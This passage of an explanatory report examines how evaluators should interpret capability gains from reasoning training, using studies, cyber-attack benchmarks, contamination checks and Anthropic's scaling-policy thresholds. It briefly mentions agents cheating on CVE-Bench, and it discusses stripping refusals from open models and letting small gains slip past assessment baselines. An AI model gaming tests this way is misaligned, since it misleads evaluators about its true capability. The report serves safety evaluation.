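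The stage also differs from the reasoning training behind o1 and R1 because Yandex trained the model on written solutions, many from stronger models, instead of using reinforcement learning. The version after the stage had also seen more training data in total, so a stricter test would give the other version the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. Outsiders can't run that test because Yandex published only the later version.

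The experiment also shows why comparing pretrained models directly can be misleading. On the 2026 HMMT mathematics competition, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 24.3% before the stage to 96.9% after it. After both versions received the same fine-tuning, they differed by only 3.8 points on a single attempt. The measures are different, but it looks as though the fine-tuning would have supplied much of the improvement without the stage.

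### Whether reasoning models learn tool use better

A reasoning model that is a poor agent at first might still learn to use tools faster than an instruction model. Yu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, one trained for long reasoning and one for following instructions. They gave each model a code interpreter, trained it with reinforcement learning on difficult problems, and measured progress mostly with contest mathematics.

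The reasoning model started with a high score but hardly used the interpreter. During training, its average number of tool calls fell to almost zero, even though the reward included a small bonus for using tools. It could already solve many of the problems by reasoning without tools, and training apparently strengthened that habit more easily than tool use.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the reasoning model on examples of real tool use before reinforcement learning. This time it did use the interpreter and improved considerably, but it only reached about the same level as the instruction model. They think it had to unlearn some of its long reasoning while learning to work with tools.

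Other work partly supports this. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes two Qwen3 thinking models as strong at long reasoning but unreliable at using tools between steps of reasoning. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to a thinking and an instruction version of Qwen3-4B, and they became about equally good at writing research plans, though that task didn't involve tools. The thinking model needed more than twice as much compute for the same number of training steps.

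These results suggest that reasoning training doesn't always give a model a head start as an agent. But they come from small models, and a mathematics contest is a poor test of tool use because a model that reasons well can solve the problems without tools. Yu and colleagues point out that long-reasoning models do use search engines when a task requires facts they lack. The reasoning model might have learned to use tools sooner on tasks that require them.

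The order of training may also matter. *MidTool* (2026) starts from two Qwen3 pretrained models and trains some copies on tool-use data before any instruction training. All copies then get the same fine-tuning on tool use, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards. This tests whether reinforcement learning helps more when a model has already practised with tools. Yandex found that it did in its own experiments, where the model with earlier tool practice trained more stably and reached a higher level.

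### How pretraining changes the effect of reinforcement learning

The most tightly controlled experiments use models trained from scratch on artificial problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that researchers disagree about reinforcement learning partly because nobody knows what commercial models saw in pretraining. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on generated arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if the intermediate steps were correct too.

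On problems as long as those used in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt but not its chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts. On longer problems it could raise both, but the best results came from training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally. The same method therefore sometimes made existing abilities more reliable and sometimes added new ones.

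Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the pretraining data included a second type of story, such as one about schools instead of zoos. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve longer problems of that type, even ones with 20 operations, when these stories made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or none.

A small difference in pretraining can thus determine whether later training has a large effect or almost none. Arithmetic stories are far simpler than agent tasks, so the 1% threshold probably won't apply to a commercial model. But if pretraining matters in a similar way for agents, an evaluator can't use a gain measured on one family of models to predict how much the same reasoning training would add to another.

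## What a small gain shows and does not show

Suppose an evaluator finds that a reasoning-trained model does only slightly better as an agent than its base model. The developer would like to release it with the same safeguards as before, and argues as follows:

1. The measured gain is small.
2. The evaluator elicited both models well.
3. The test tasks represent the dangerous ones.
4. No danger threshold lies within the error of the measurement.
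5. The retrained model therefore needs no new safeguards.

Anthropic once had a rule based on similar reasoning. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model got a full assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant that it showed a gain of at least 4x in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or that it had had six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with better methods, so three times the compute and three times the efficiency make 9x. A company officer could also order an assessment. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

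A gain of just under 4x can be quite noticeable. On the invented curve used to illustrate compute-equivalent gain, which has a slope of 1.1, it would take a model from 50% to almost 66%.

### Testing the premises

A small estimated gain doesn't establish that the true gain is small. To establish that, the evaluator has to decide how big a gain would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. In the invented comparison of two models on 100 tasks, the paired difference had a standard error of 4.6 points. Even if the two scores had been equal, the interval would have run from about −9 to +9 points. Ruling out a gain of 5 points would take about 320 tasks, again assuming equal scores. Running that many is feasible for short tasks that a program can score, so the premise is easiest to defend for those tasks.

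Poor elicitation can hide a gain. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that leaving out the prompt recommended by the model's developer lowered its mathematics scores by 5–10%. An evaluator who left out the recommended prompt for only the newer of two models could miss a real improvement.

Developers make such mistakes too. In an October 2024 review still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. If testers underestimate both models equally, they may measure the gain correctly without learning how capable either model is. The best support for this premise is evidence that the testers put equal effort into both models and that further effort had stopped raising either score.

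Showing that the tasks represent the dangerous ones is harder. Anthropic moved away from tests specified in advance because they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One defence is to use a test that is easier than the real task. The Last Ones, for example, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The network has no active defenders, the agent pays no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers deliberately included a path to the end. A model that can't finish this attack is unlikely to succeed against a well-defended network.

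That defence doesn't work for Kimi K3, which finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly below the frontier. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. They still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

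Kimi K3's results also show that sampling error can hide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that finishes the attack 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). After ten failures, a true success rate as high as 25% is still plausible. An evaluator could therefore see a small rise in average steps and no complete attacks, and wrongly conclude that the model can't complete one.

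The premise is much safer when the base model is far from any threshold. If it never gets past step 5 of 32, another step or two won't produce a complete attack. For stronger models, it is hard to know how far away the threshold is. Anthropic's original policy called for a 6x safety buffer in scaling, but the company acknowledged in the 2024 review that its techniques couldn't confidently predict the buffer. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

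The argument also assumes that the old safeguards were good enough for the base model and that the training did not make the model more willing to help with harmful tasks. If the base model was already unsafe, a small gain does not show that the retrained model is safe. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests posed as single questions, but never refused on ten tasks where it had to develop working attacks as an agent. A retrained model that refuses less often could be more dangerous even if it gained no ability, so an evaluator should test its refusals separately.

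With those additions, the argument is reasonable for a modest update to a model that is far from dangerous. It is much weaker for a model near a threshold, where a small gain could be enough to cross it.

### Four explanations for a small gain

A small measured gain can mean that the training made no difference to the model as an agent. If so, the gap should stay close to zero as the evaluator adds tasks, but it would also stay there if the test can't detect an improvement. To rule this out, the evaluator can add a third model that other tests have shown to be slightly better than the base model. If the third model scores higher than the base model and the retrained one doesn't, the training probably had little effect on what the test measures.

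Alternatively, the test may be too coarse. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models show how much the choice of test can matter (scores in per cent):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
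| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 is within two points of Mythos Preview on the science and mathematics questions, but more than 35 points behind on PortBench and ExploitBench. Someone who saw only the top two rows would think the models were about equally capable.

A test can also be too hard, or its scoring too crude. In ExploitBench, a model must turn a known flaw in a browser component into the most powerful attack it can, and it gets credit for intermediate results. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. It still scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. If UK AISI and CAISI had counted only the final stage, Kimi K3 would have scored zero, and they couldn't have measured its lead over a weaker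 model. If a clear gain appears when the evaluator uses harder tasks or finer scoring and changes nothing else, the original test was too coarse.

A bottleneck can hide better reasoning. Suppose a task requires both working tool use and correct reasoning, and that the two succeed or fail independently. Tool use works 30% of the time for both models, while training raises the success rate of the reasoning from 50% to 80%:

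Base model: 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

Reasoning model: 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

The gain is 9 points. If someone then fixes the tools so that they work 90% of the time, the scores become 45% and 72%, and the gain is 27 points. To look for a bottleneck, the evaluator can give both models the same help, such as a simpler command format or a working software installation. If the gap widens a lot, the original test understated the improvement in reasoning. This matters especially for open models, because users can fine-tune them on tool use after release.

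Finally, the model may have improved a lot on a few kinds of task and hardly at all on the rest. In late 2025 CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" over DeepSeek V3.1. It led by about 5 points on average across three agent tests, but it was level with V3.1 on the hacking challenges in Cybench, 1.4 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and 13.8 points ahead on CVE-Bench, where agents exploit known software flaws. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the CVE-Bench result matters more than the average.

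Some of that lead may come from cheating, which agents had sometimes done on CVE-Bench in CAISI's earlier tests. To confirm that a gain is confined to certain tasks, the evaluator can write new tasks of the same kind, close any loopholes and run both models several times. A concentrated gain will reappear on the new tasks but not elsewhere, while a lucky result will mostly disappear.

### Large gains with the wrong explanation

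Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and credit a large gain to reasoning training when something else caused it. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* describes Kimi K2 Thinking as a reasoning variant of Kimi K2 Instruct with the same architecture. According to the model description in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, Moonshot AI also built it to reason while calling tools, for 200 to 300 calls in a row. A gain over Kimi K2 Instruct could therefore come partly from the work on tool use, so comparing the two models may not isolate what reasoning adds.

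If Kimi K2 Thinking did much better than Kimi K2 Instruct on long tasks, practice with tools could account for most of the difference. An evaluator with enough hardware could check this by fine-tuning the Instruct model on records of tool use that contain no long reasoning. If that removed most of the difference, reasoning training would explain little of the improvement.

Leaked tests can produce a large gain that isn't real. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI described as uncontaminated. This suggests that the public tests may have overstated the model's ability.

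The scores in the table give this only mixed support. If we treat them as success rates, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on the private PortBench. Leaked solutions could produce that pattern. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so GLM-5.2 is no closer to Opus 4.8 on the public test than on the private one. GPT-5.5 may instead be unusually good at rewriting programs.

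An evaluator comparing a reasoning model with its base model can get stronger evidence by writing new tasks that closely match the public ones in type and difficulty. A gain from leaked tasks should shrink on the new tasks, while a gain from better reasoning should remain.

### When the cause matters

The cause of a real gain usually doesn't matter when deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because a model that can now break into a company's network is equally dangerous whatever caused the gain. But the evaluator needs to know the gain is real, because a model that memorised leaked answers won't do as well on new targets.

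There is an exception when the cause affects which safeguards will work. If a model can carry out an attack only by thinking for a very long time, its developer can limit thinking time for most customers. That won't work for an open model, since users can set the limit themselves.

The cause matters much more for forecasting. Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher than its predecessor, and 12 of those points come from making fewer formatting mistakes in its commands. If it now gets the format right 99% of the time, its successor can't repeat that improvement. But if the 12 points came from reasoning training and the developer plans ten times as much of it, another large gain is quite possible.

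Reasoning training was cheap compared with pretraining for the early models that Epoch AI studied. If it can produce a dangerous ability by itself, someone with moderate resources could add that ability to an open model that passed its tests a year ago. Far fewer people could produce the ability if it also required a much better pretrained model.

### Comparing a model with the frontier

Government evaluators often compare a model with the best ones available instead of with its own base model. CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with three American models and three from DeepSeek, but not with Kimi K2 Instruct. It concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. Kimi K2 Thinking would rank the same whether it was much better than Kimi K2 Instruct or barely better, so the results can't show how much Moonshot AI's further training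 added.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI estimated the distance to the frontier in time. It combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The probability that model i succeeds at task j is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A lead of 100 points multiplies them by about 1.8, which raises a 50% chance of success to 64%.

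CAISI then compared the release dates of models with similar ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In a separate calculation for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months before it. The single lag figure that people tend to quote therefore depends on which abilities it includes.

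This method is poorly suited to finding an uneven gain. The formula assumes that a more capable model's odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task. If reasoning training greatly improves a model on one type of task and does nothing for the others, the model will seem to have improved a little on all of them.

Comparing a model with the frontier helps determine whether its release gives people abilities they couldn't already get elsewhere, but the comparison can mislead if the models have different safeguards. CAISI turned off the companies' outer safeguards when it measured the American models in the table, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals, so it could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that blocks the request.

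A model can also be dangerous without adding much to what is already available. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for arguments that the company's systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

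### When further training calls for a new analysis

Anthropic has replaced its 4x rule with one that relies more on judgment. It now publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment and automated research. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks of the last two kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

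The rule sets no numerical margin and doesn't depend on the type of training. A developer can't skip the analysis because a model has had only reasoning training, but it can largely decide for itself what counts as significant. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, in which it may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A small measured gain would be an obvious justification, so that measurement still needs to be reliable.

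The choice of baseline determines whether small gains can add up unnoticed. Suppose a developer releases three models in a row, each with 3x the effective compute of the one before. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the first would fall below the 4x margin. The second would be 9x ahead of the last fully assessed model and would need a full assessment. If the developer compared each model only with the one before it, none of the three would need a full assessment, despite a total gain of 27x.

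Under the current rule, a public analysis of a model's risks can raise the baseline even if it appears only in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. If every system card contains such an analysis, a series of small gains might never trigger the rule. The regular risk reports are a backstop because they must cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models, but several small updates could come out between reports.
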